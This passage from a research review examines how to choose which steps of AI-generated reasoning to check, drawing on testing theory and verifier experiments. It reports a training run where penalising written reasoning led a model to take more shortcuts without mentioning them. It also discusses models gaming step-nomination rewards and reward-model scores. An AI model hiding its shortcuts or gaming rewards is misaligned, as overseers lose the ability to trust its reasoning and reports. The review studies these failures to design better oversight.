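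The right way to alter a step depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. The experimenter can test whether the step caused the model's answer by replacing it and letting the model continue, but the model may give the same answer even when the argument no longer supports it. To test whether the conclusion logically depends on the step, the experimenter could tell a separate judge to assume the step is false and ask whether the rest still supports the conclusion. The owner needs the second test, which is only as reliable as the judge.

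This training would need to close two loopholes. The step that states the answer will often have the largest effect, so nominating it can't count. And if the same reward also shaped the explanation, the model could learn to write explanations with one conspicuously fragile step. Training only the nominations, on existing explanations, would prevent that.

Scoring nominations takes fewer continuations than Xiong and colleagues' figure of 1,600 suggests, because the score has to detect only large effects. By the same kind of calculation, about 20 continuations from each side are enough to detect an effect of 0.40.

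Existing methods each do part of this. SRPO gets a model to name a step, but only after telling the model that it has failed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* measures a step's effect by changing the model's parameters, then trains on the result. The researchers measured the steps of 1,000 correct traces, labeled the top 40% as important, and trained a separate model to predict the labels. During reinforcement learning, they used these predictions, rather than asking the model being trained to name steps, to protect important steps from a length penalty and reduce the reward for unimportant ones. Responses became up to 62% shorter, and average accuracy rose by up to 8.4 points.

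Li, Guo and colleagues did the third part with Qwen3-8B. They scored the model's reports against what really happened, but the reports were about hints in the question instead of steps in the reasoning.

Even the complete signal would reward a model for finding steps that matter, whether or not they are likely to be wrong. The owner also needs to know which of those steps are likely to be wrong, so the score would also have to reflect how often steps of that kind fail when someone checks them.

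### Does the reward change the reasoning or only the words?

The main objection to all such training is that rewarding what a model says about its reasoning may change what it says without changing the reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

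Training on nominations could fail in a similar way. If a model lost reward whenever the step it named was false, it could learn to name safe steps instead of doubtful ones.

In Google's run, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving something out. Developers can address this by tying the reward to a measured outcome. If the reward depends on the effect of altering the step the model nominates, different wording earns nothing unless it points to a step with a larger effect. SRPO instead avoids the problem by rewarding correct answers and never the choice of step.

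*VeriGate* provides some evidence that this kind of anchoring helps. When its researchers trained models directly on combined PRM scores, the scores rose but the number of correct answers stayed flat. Their own method uses the answer check when some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, and uses step scores only when every attempt fails. It reduced the exploitation of PRM scores, and average accuracy rose by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. Its weakness is that it relies on the PRM for the hardest problems, where PRM scores matched correctness least well in the researchers' own data.

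DeepSeekMath-V2 is more vulnerable to false assessments because its reward for honesty depends on other models' judgments. A false assessment that both checkers accept would receive the same reward as a true one.

Measured outcomes also don't remove all pressure on the reasoning trace. Developers can ask for the nomination in a separate reply and train only on that reply, but the same parameters produce the trace, so what the model learns from the reply may carry over to the trace. An experiment on nominations would therefore have to test whether the traces had changed, for example by comparing, before and after training, how often the model takes shortcuts without mentioning them.

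## When should checking be concentrated on one step, in theory?

Concentrating checks on one step helps when a single check often misses a flaw, a repeated check has a fresh chance of catching it, and the checker has a good idea where the flaw is. If one check nearly always catches a flaw, it is better to check every step once. Language models tend to miss the same flaws each time they check, so concentration helps less often than it would if repeated checks were independent. Figures in the worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

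### Which step to check first

Suppose a conclusion needs all *n* steps of an argument, so one wrong step makes the argument fail. Engineers call this a series system. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) describes the usual way to test one, which is to check components until one fails or all have passed. The order of the tests affects the average effort needed, but not the result.

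The cheapest order, on average, is to check steps from the lowest to the highest value of this ratio:

cost of checking the step ÷ chance that the step is wrong

The rule assumes that steps fail independently and that checks are never wrong. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the field, credits the rule to a 1972 paper by Butterworth. However, *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) names three earlier authors who found it independently, two of them in 1960.

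For example, step A costs 1 unit of effort to check and has a 2% chance of being wrong, and step B costs 4 units and has a 20% chance. The ratios are 50 for A and 20 for B, so B comes first. The checker needs the second check only if the first step passes, so the average costs are:

- B first: 4 + 0.80 × 1 = 4.80
- A first: 1 + 0.98 × 4 = 4.92

The saving is small because the rule reduces effort only when an argument is broken. Both steps are right 78% of the time, and the checker then has to do both checks in either order. The rule determines only which step to check first, and does not imply that one check is enough.

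The time a check takes can move the weakest link down the list. Suppose the shop's owner needs one minute to confirm each of the two times in the outage explanation, but 30 minutes to search the records for other changes. With the probabilities used earlier, the ratio is 50 for the installation time, 100 for the outage time and 150 for "nothing else changed". The owner should confirm the two times first, although "nothing else changed" is ten times as likely to be wrong as the installation time. The search should come first only if it took less than ten minutes. The earlier ranking, which multiplied Birnbaum importance by doubt, did not account for checking time.

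The same ratio gives the best order for checking components when exactly one has failed. Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, applied it to motorcycle engines. For each of five symptoms, two experienced mechanics gave the order in which they would check the possible causes, and estimated how likely each cause was and how long it took to check. For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic's order took 50 minutes on average, while ordering by the ratio took 32 because it began with the most likely cause, an air leak. Across both mechanics and all five symptoms, ordering by the ratio cut the time by an average of 14%.

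Those times come from the mechanics' own estimates, and the rule gives the best possible order for those estimates. So the study shows that the mechanics' habits didn't fit their estimates, not that the rule repairs real motorcycles faster. The rule kept its advantage even when the estimates could be off by a factor of about 2.5, so rough probabilities may be good enough. But the mechanics disagreed even about which parts failed most often. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) addresses such uncertainty by giving each failure probability a range and looking for the plan with the lowest expected cost in the worst case.

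### One step or every step?

Real checks miss things. Suppose exactly one of the *n* steps is wrong and the checker can afford *n* checks. A selector, which could be a person or a model, picks the flawed step with probability *q*. Each check of the flawed step catches the flaw with probability *d*, independently of the other checks. The chances of finding the flaw are:

- one check on every step: *d*
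- all *n* checks on the chosen step: *q*(1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ)

Targeting therefore wins when

*q* > *d* / (1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ)

The table gives the value that *q* has to exceed:

| Chance that one check catches the flaw | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Concentrating checks on one step makes more sense when each check is weak. If a check catches the flaw only 20% of the time, ten checks of the right step catch it 89% of the time, so even a mediocre selector is worth using. If one check catches it 90% of the time, nine more add little and would be more useful on other steps.

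The threshold is never lower than *d*, so the selector must pick the flawed step out of the whole explanation at least as often as a check of that step would catch the flaw. This is hard to achieve if the same model both selects the step and checks it. Concentrating checks on a randomly chosen step is never the better option.

The conclusion depends on every step here, so the selector only has to judge which one is vulnerable. If an explanation also contained steps the conclusion didn't depend on, the selector could rule those out, which would leave fewer candidates and raise *q*.

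### Splitting the checks

The checker doesn't have to choose between the two extremes. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes a rule for finding an object hidden in one of several boxes when a search can miss it. David Blackwell found the rule, and so, independently, did Black in 1965. If *p* is the initial chance that the object is in a box, the next search should go to the box with the highest value of

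*p*(1 − *d*)ᵐ⁻¹*d* ÷ cost

where *m* is 1 for the first search of that box, 2 for the second, and so on. Each failed search makes it less likely that the object is there, so the other boxes gradually become better places to look.

Suppose an explanation has ten steps and one flaw. The selector's favorite step has a 40% chance of containing it, and the other nine steps are equally likely to contain it otherwise. With ten checks of equal cost, the chances of finding the flaw are:

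| Chance that one check catches the flaw | All ten on the favorite | One on each step | Best split | What the best split is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 | Nine on the favorite, one on another step |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.58 | Three on the favorite, one on each of seven others |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | One on each step |

For checks of moderate strength, the best split clearly beats both extremes. A practical policy would be to check the suspicious step a few times and then move on, though this too assumes that repeated checks are independent.

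### False alarms

False alarms add up over a long explanation. If each check of a correct step has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, checking ten correct steps raises at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Suppose one in five ten-step explanations contains one flawed step, and a check catches it half the time. Checking every step then raises an alarm on about 68% of flawed explanations and 40% of sound ones. Because sound explanations are more common, only about 30% of flagged explanations contain a flaw.

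Targeting one step doesn't automatically reduce false alarms, since ten independent checks of one correct step also raise at least one alarm 40% of the time. But because the checks all test the same step, the checker can require two alarms before rejecting it, which cuts the false alarms to 9%. With *d* at 0.5, ten checks of a flawed step still catch the flaw 99% of the time under this rule. With *d* at 0.2, the rule lowers the catch rate from 89% to 62% and raises the selector's threshold from 0.22 to 0.32.

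Measured false-alarm rates can exceed 5%. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports that its verifier wrongly rejected 11.4% and wrongly accepted 9.7% on ProcessBench. If ten separate checks each had an 11.4% false-alarm rate, 70% of sound explanations would fail at least one.

In practice, false alarms may add up more slowly than they would if checks were independent. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini check each proof as a whole, then in halves, then in quarters, and rejected the proof if any check found a flaw. On 1,000 olympiad solutions, the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 91.7% with a single check to 85.0% with up to seven. Seven independent checks, each with the single check's false-alarm rate, would have accepted only about 55%. The share of flawed proofs caught rose from about 66% to 82%.

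Some of the apparent false alarms were justified. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but human graders had marked correct, and found critical errors in ten and minor errors in six. The other four objections were groundless, compared with 18 of 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after it. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that check steps while a model is still writing. The model may build on a wrong step that the verifier accepts, but it can often just try again when the verifier rejects a right one. Still, a strict verifier can raise many false alarms. In some of the paper's theoretical examples, allowing one more missed error eliminates an arbitrarily large number of them.

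A false alarm about a finished explanation may send the shop's owner on a needless search through the records. The simple ordering rule doesn't account for this. *Reliability diagnostic strategies for series systems under imperfect testing* (1987) includes the cost of stopping at a false alarm, and replaces the simple ratio with a heuristic for choosing the order.

### Repeated checks miss the same flaws

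The case for targeting depends most on the assumption that checks are independent, which is common in research on verifiers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) runs three checks on each reasoning trace and calculates as if they were independent. On that assumption, a verifier that wrongly accepts 20% of bad traces would accept only 0.8% of them all three times.

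Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the assumption. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged the same answers ten times each. On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The effective number of independent verdicts is

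*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the number of verdicts and ρ is the correlation. Ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Their statistical model, the beta-binomial, gives each item its own chance of a given verdict. Applied to flaws, this means that a model catches some almost every time and others almost never. The chance that all *n* checks miss is then the product of

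(*b* + *i*) / (*a* + *b* + *i*), for *i* = 0 to *n* − 1

where *a* = *d*(1 − ρ)/ρ and *b* = (1 − *d*)(1 − ρ)/ρ. For a ten-step explanation, correlation raises the selector's thresholds as follows:

| Chance that one check catches the flaw | Independent checks | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

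When the correlation between repeated checks of the same step is 0.8, concentrating checks on one step loses most of its advantage, because a weak checker then needs a selector that finds the flaw more than two-thirds of the time. But correlation also reduces false alarms. At a correlation of 0.5, ten checks of one correct step raise an alarm 14% of the time, compared with 40% if the checks are independent.

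Zhang and Martinez's models were small, mostly answered without extended reasoning, and judged whole answers instead of steps. But *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports a similar result for a stronger model. When GPT-5.5 checked research-level proofs in the ordinary way, one run found 54% of the errors that referees had identified, and further runs added almost nothing. If the runs had been independent, a second would have raised the figure to 79%. Splitting the proofs into self-contained modules, each with its premises stated, raised the share found in one run to 66%, but repeated runs brought it only to 71%.

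Using different models helps only partly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. A second check probably helps more if it uses different evidence, such as the certificate records in the outage case.

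### More than one flaw

Flawed explanations often contain several flaws, as some of the AI-written research proofs described earlier did. If two of ten steps are wrong, checking every step gives two chances to catch a problem. The selector can also pick either flawed step, but its threshold still rises, from 0.22 to 0.40 for checks with *d* = 0.2 and from 0.50 to 0.75 for checks with *d* = 0.5. Finding either flaw is enough to reject the explanation, but repairing it requires finding both.

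Errors also cluster, because one mistake can lead to others. In a small study of logic puzzles, *SymStep* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning did worse than answering directly on puzzles with many linked constraints, and attributed this to undetected contradictions that accumulate and cause more errors. When errors cluster, a checker that finds a wrong step should then check the steps around it, and the simple ordering rule no longer applies. According to Ünlüyurt, finding the best order is NP-complete when steps can depend on each other in any way, so no known method solves every case quickly. A fast method can find an order that requires at most four times the minimum amount of checking.

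Some flaws come from how steps are combined, not from any single step. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many AI agents for mathematical research, notes that sections can be plausible on their own but fail together as a proof, for example because one section uses a result from another under the wrong assumptions. In one olympiad proof from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a proposition showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used the proposition as if it had shown that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. A checker that saw the lemma without the proposition's exact wording could easily miss this error. The break-even formula doesn't cover these flaws, because it assumes that the flaw is in a single step.

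### Conclusions with backups

The ordering rule also changes if the conclusion doesn't need every step. When any one of several supports is enough, the checker should start with the support that has the lowest ratio of checking effort to the chance that it is right, and stop as soon as it finds one that is right.

In the outage explanation, suppose the release notes and the list of changed files each take five minutes to check. Considered alone, the release notes have a ratio of 5 ÷ 0.10 = 50, which would tie them with the installation time for first place. But the conclusion needs only one of the two sources. Checking the pair takes 5.5 minutes on average and has a 1% chance of finding both wrong, so the pair's ratio is 550 and it should be checked last. Ünlüyurt reports that handling each group as a unit is optimal for trees with two levels, like this one, but that for more complicated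 trees it can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses mathematics papers whose authors later acknowledged errors. One author corrected a lemma and reported that the main results were unchanged. Another found that a lemma's proof was wrong and no longer knew whether the main result was true. A checker with limited time should have started with the second of these lemmas, because its error put the main result in doubt.

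### The cost of choosing

The break-even formula assumes that choosing a step uses none of the checking budget. If choosing uses as much of the budget as *s* checks, only *n* − *s* remain for the chosen step. Using half of a ten-check budget on the choice raises the threshold from 0.22 to 0.30 when *d* is 0.2, and from 0.50 to 0.52 when *d* is 0.5. Choosing can therefore use a fairly large share of the budget and still be worthwhile. But a selector that checks every step before choosing one has already used as much of the budget as uniform checking would.

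*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) uses a small learned scorer to rank the possible next steps while a model solves a problem. A verifier that needs more computation then checks only the top few. On the MATH benchmark, this used 44% fewer verifier calls than methods such as majority voting and was more accurate. But the count of verifier calls excludes the computation used for scoring, and training the scorer required verifier labels for every candidate step at the points it visited. Choosing a promising next step is also a different task from finding a doubtful step in a finished explanation.

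Checks can also share the work of reading. A verifier usually has to read the whole explanation before it can judge any step, but it can then judge all ten steps without rereading. Suppose one reading takes as much work as two checks, and every repeated check of the chosen step needs a fresh reading. One reading and ten checks take 12 units of work, which is enough for only four fresh checks of a single step. With *d* at 0.2, the selector's threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.34, even if those four checks are fully independent.

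## Does targeted checking beat uniform checking in experiments?

In experiments so far, checking a few chosen steps has solved about as many problems as checking every step, but not clearly more, and has used much less compute. Several of these systems still run a lightweight model or compute a score on every step to decide which ones deserve a check that takes more compute. Where a computer can check every step reliably with almost no compute, as in formal proof, there is no reason to check only some of them.

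### Coding agents

The most direct comparison is in *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), which studied coding agents. A coding agent is a model that works on software in a series of steps, each a single action such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test. To check a step, the agent proposed several possible next actions and judged which one to carry out, rather than looking for a mistake in a finished explanation.

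The agent, MiniMax-M2.7, worked on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. A separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, sorted the steps into phases, so that the researchers could check only the steps in one phase. These are the results with five proposed actions per check, with costs relative to the agent working without checks:

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
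|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Fixing the code | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Closing phase | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only the closing phase, about two steps per task, did best. But it beat checking every step by three tasks out of 500, and checking every fifth step by eight. The researchers ran each kind of checking once, and the agent's results without any checks had a spread of 1.4 points, or seven tasks, between runs. The closing phase was also the best of five selections they tried, and the best of several noisy results is usually an overestimate.

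The table therefore doesn't establish that the closing phase is the right one to check, or even that checking helps. The difference in overhead is much clearer. Checking every step added 132% and checking the closing phase added 29%, although the second figure excludes the overhead of labeling the phases.

### A small model that picks the steps

Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to choose the steps. The trained model, SWE-Verifier, scores every action the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, SWE-Verifier scores them too, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. They trained SWE-Verifier on about 30,000 actions rated by GPT-5.6, which could see the result of each action.

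The researchers tested SWE-Verifier on MiniMax-M2.7 and on a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the spread between runs:

| Checking | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: cost | DeepSeek: solved | DeepSeek: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% ± 1.4 | 1.00 | 72.6% ± 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Chosen steps, trained small model | 77.2% ± 0.9 | 1.09 | 74.3% ± 1.0 | 1.13 |
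| Chosen steps, untrained small model | 76.9% ± 1.2 | 1.20 | 73.6% ± 0.4 | 1.17 |
| Every step, untrained small model | 76.4% ± 0.7 | 2.26 | 72.5% ± 0.7 | 2.03 |
| Every step, the agent itself | 75.3% ± 1.9 | 3.35 | 72.7% ± 0.9 | 3.99 |

The trained version raised MiniMax-M2.7's score from 75.47% to 77.20% while comparing alternatives at only 3.4% of steps. That gain is close to the variation between runs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained almost the same amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

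A simpler trained version compared alternatives at only 0.45% of MiniMax-M2.7's steps, about once every five tasks, yet it gained 1.5 points. If the comparisons caused that gain, about 100 of them must have turned seven failures into successes. That is possible, but runs without any checking also varied by seven tasks, so the gain may be chance.

The fairest comparison of targeted and uniform checking is between the two rows with the untrained small model, because the same model judges the actions in both. Targeted checking solved 0.5 points more tasks for MiniMax-M2.7 and 1.1 points more for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in both cases it added about a sixth as much to the cost as uniform checking did. So targeting saved a lot of money with no sign of lost accuracy. The evidence for that is stronger than the evidence that targeting improves accuracy.

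Two of the study's choices favor SWE-Verifier. The researchers set its threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the same 500 tasks, so some of the gain may come from fitting the threshold to the test tasks. They also left out the compute used by the small model. The best version calls that model twice for every action the agent proposes, once to write criteria and once to apply them, and a task takes about 46 actions. If scoring an action took a tenth as much compute as producing it, SWE-Verifier's extra compute would roughly double, from 9% to 19%. That would still be far less than comparing alternatives at every step, but SWE-Verifier would be combining a light check of every step with a compute-heavy check of a few.

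More checking sometimes lowered the success rate. On the 202 tasks, the simpler trained version solved 72.3% when it compared alternatives at 0.5% of steps. It solved 67.2% when it compared them at every step, which was below the agent's 68.5% with no checks. Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because the training examples contrasted clearly different actions from strong and weak models, whereas one agent's proposals may differ only slightly. Each needless comparison then gives the verifier another chance to replace a good action with a worse one.

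Telling the agent about the checks lowered performance more. When MiniMax-M2.7 was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that they should be diverse, it solved only 69% to 70% of the tasks. It seems to have spent its early steps producing alternatives instead of working out what was wrong.

### Cheap checks first, expensive checks when in doubt

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study systems that can either trust a score that takes few resources to compute or run a more demanding check that settles the matter. They prove that if the score is an accurate probability, the best policy has two thresholds. It accepts steps that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends only the steps in between to the more demanding check.

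Suppose, for example, that a resource-intensive check has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong step has a loss of 5, and rejecting a right step has a loss of 4. If a step has a 90% chance of being right, accepting it has an expected loss of 0.5, so the system should accept it without a check. At 60%, accepting has an expected loss of 2 and rejecting 2.4, so the system should check. At 10%, rejecting has an expected loss of only 0.4, so the system should reject the step. In this example, the system should accept steps above 80%, reject steps below 25%, and check those in between.

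The most doubtful steps therefore get no resource-intensive check, because while the model is still working, the system can discard them and have it try again. Someone with a finished explanation can't discard its most doubtful step and keep the conclusion, so that step may be the one to check.

In the researchers' main test of step-by-step checking, a model solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. Their method also sends a few random steps to the resource-intensive checker to detect errors in its thresholds.

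| Method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle | Cheap checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 | 0 |
| Expensive check when in doubt, strict setting | 43.1% | 2.87 | 5.19 |
| Expensive check when in doubt, loose setting | 39.0% | 1.24 | 5.18 |
| Cheap checks only | 33.6% | 0 | 6.00 |

Checking every step was slightly more accurate, as expected when the resource-intensive checker never makes a mistake. The strict setting lowered accuracy by about one point and used that checker 46% less. The trade-off was worse on the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, where the system checked whole answers. Cutting the checks from 2.8 to 2 per problem lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%. The preliminary score was less decisive on those problems, so it could settle fewer cases by itself.

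Qu's method for choosing among possible next steps produced a larger advantage for selective checking. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, the verifier was a process reward model, and the test was 500 MATH problems. A program first threw out proposed steps that were malformed or contradicted something already established. These are the results as Qu added each part of the method:

| Which proposed steps the verifier checks | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
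|---|---|---|
| All | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| All that pass the program's tests | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| A fixed number of the highest-ranked | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| A varying number of the highest-ranked | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Going from 64 calls to 44.8 saves 30%, not the 44% stated in the paper's abstract. The ten-point rise in accuracy is too large to be sampling error on 500 problems, but its cause is less clear. Checking more proposals shouldn't lower accuracy by itself, but the verifier may have wrongly approved some of them, or the extra checks may have used up a budget that the model needed later in the problem.

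Qu's explanation is that the method spends more checks where the proposals are hard to tell apart. But with a positive coefficient, the paper's formula assigns more checks where the proposals' scores are further apart. The results support ranking proposals before checking them, but they don't establish how many to check.

### Screening the opening

A simpler policy is to check the same place every time. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, chose the start of the reasoning trace, because a bad start often leads to a wrong answer. They made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer immediately after its first step, then compared that answer with the one it gave after reasoning to the end. The final answer was right 80% of the time when the early answer was right, but only 40% of the time when the early answer was wrong.

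Some of that gap reflects difficulty, since a hard problem makes both answers more likely to be wrong. Among problems grouped by difficulty, the gaps were still 33 to 43 points. But the "first step" in this test ran until the model changed course with a word such as "Alternatively", so it could contain a complete first attempt. The result is therefore better evidence about first attempts than about opening premises.

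In the screening experiment, an opening was the first 512 tokens of an attempt. A model wrote 64 openings for each problem, a process reward model scored them, and the first model finished only the 16 highest-scoring ones. The final answer was the most common one among those 16. Across six models, this used 27% to 29% of the tokens needed to finish all 64 attempts, and average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests changed by −0.8 to +1.1 points.

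The useful control is 16 attempts without screening, which used 25% of the tokens. Screening beat it by 0.9 to 3.3 points. Three of the four tests had only 30 problems each, so for most models the advantage amounts to a few problems, but screening did better for all six models. Openings of 256 tokens worked less well, probably because they were too short for the reward model to judge well.

Liao and colleagues compared early screening with majority voting, not with checking every step. Their method chooses among attempts rather than looking for the step each one depends on. Their results are evidence that an early check can save a lot of computation when a model is going to make many attempts anyway.

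### Checking again or reasoning for longer

A comparison of targeted and uniform checking can leave out a better option, which is to spend the effort on the initial reasoning instead. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) included that option in a study of when to recheck a whole answer, rather than a single step. A small trained model decided which of Qwen3-4B's answers to recheck. Qwen3-4B then had to devise at least two checks of the answer, such as substituting it back into the problem, and change the answer only if a check failed.

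These are the results on 500 MATH problems:

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short first attempt (limit of 4,096 tokens) | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
| Short attempt, always recheck | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Short attempt, recheck 48% of answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| Longer first attempt (limit of 8,192 tokens) | 76.0% | 5,124 | – |

Selective rechecking changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than constant rechecking did, a statistically significant difference, and there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy. But allowing the model a longer first attempt worked as well as selective rechecking and used 28% fewer tokens.

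Many of the short attempts failed because the model ran out of tokens, so rechecking mostly gave it a chance to finish. On school arithmetic, only 38 of 1,319 attempts hit the token limit. Rechecking raised accuracy on those 38 from 16% to 53%, but lowered it on the completed attempts from 95.7% to 94.6%. Selecting answers to recheck with a simple formula, based on signs such as whether the attempt had finished, worked almost as well as using the trained model, and neither method had to identify where the reasoning was weak.

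Constant rechecking did the most harm on common-sense questions. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%, and almost 6% of all answers changed from right to wrong. On such questions, the model may have nothing to recalculate or substitute back, so it can only reconsider its judgment without new evidence.

Dip and colleagues recommend setting the length of the first attempt before adding any selective checks. In their coding experiments, however, Zou and colleagues compared SWE-Verifier only with checking every step and with choosing among three complete attempts, not with an agent that spent an extra 9% on reasoning before it acted.

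### Suspicion before testing

A model can also choose what to check by asking how it might be wrong. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents BlackSwan, a method that applies this to agents acting for a user. In the paper's example, an agent has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. If the agent looks only for evidence that supports its planned split, it may confirm the amount and the guest list on the invitation but miss a message in which one guest canceled, and so split the bill incorrectly even though every check succeeded.

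Before an agent changes anything, BlackSwan makes it go through three stages:

1. **Expect:** The agent predicts what the action will accomplish.
2. **Suspect:** It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and ties each one to a part of the code it is about to run.
3. **Test:** It looks for evidence on every suspicion, using what it has already seen or new actions that only read information.

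If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent has to draft a different action. Suspicions that the agent can't settle without acting don't block the action.

A suspicion must concern something that would affect the action and that observations can settle. Before any check, the agent therefore names something close to a load-bearing premise that might be false. The premise doesn't have to appear in the agent's reasoning. An agent about to remove the shop's update would have to predict that the servers will recover, then say what could prevent that, such as an expired certificate.

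Oh and colleagues keep the second and third stages apart because an agent that raises and tests concerns at the same time tends to raise only those it expects to resolve easily. If it already has the update logs open, for example, it may ask only questions that those logs can answer. Writing the list in advance also prevents the agent from dropping awkward concerns, because it has to give a verdict on each one. Scientists preregister their hypotheses before collecting data for the same reason.

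The researchers tested this separation on 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulation in which agents use nine apps on a user's behalf. The agent was Qwen3.5-27B with its extended reasoning switched off. The table gives the share of tasks it completed:

| What the agent asks | List written before testing | Concerns formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
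| What has to be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking about faults helped only when the agent had to write the list first. Without a list, the two questions gave the same result. The spread between runs of the full method was about three points, so the nine-point benefit of writing the list first is fairly secure, but the benefit of asking about faults is less certain.

With extended reasoning on, BlackSwan completed 84.7% of these tasks. The same agent completed 58.4% without checks, and ACCORD, the best rival method, completed 69.8%. ACCORD looks for evidence that an action's requirements hold and approves the action by default. In more than half of ACCORD's failures, its checks never covered the app where the mistake was, compared with 11% of BlackSwan's failures.

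BlackSwan was also better at checking an agent's final action. It rejected that action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones, whereas ACCORD's rejections were unrelated to whether the task failed. A check at that point is the last chance to notice something the agent forgot to do, which may also be why the closing phase looked promising in the coding study.

BlackSwan's results are not evidence that targeting saves effort. BlackSwan examines every action that changes something, and it rejected 54% of the actions it examined. On three of the four models tested, it completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the agent without checks, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. Some of the gain may come from looking at more of the user's data.

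### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have a model name one step of its own explanation and then compare checking only that step with checking every step, using equal resources. SWE-Verifier uses a separate model to pick the steps, and its two kinds of checking use different amounts of resources. In BlackSwan, the agent flags its own doubts, but it may flag several, and the experiments don't include uniform checking with the same resources.

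A fair test would give each method the same number of tokens, including those spent choosing which step to check. One group of explanations would have all its checks on the step the model nominated, and another would have them spread over every step. A third group would need all its checks on one random step, because the first group's gains might come from checking one step repeatedly, not from the choice of step. The results of Dip and colleagues suggest a fourth group, in which the model spends the whole budget on longer reasoning.

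### When every check is nearly free

The case for uniform checking is strongest in formal proof. Every step of a formal proof follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, so a program can check all of it. The checker is small and is itself verified. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

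A computer can easily check a formal proof, but writing one used to take experts years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it. No person could check 13 million lines, but the computer checks every step, so nobody has to decide which theorems deserve the closest look.

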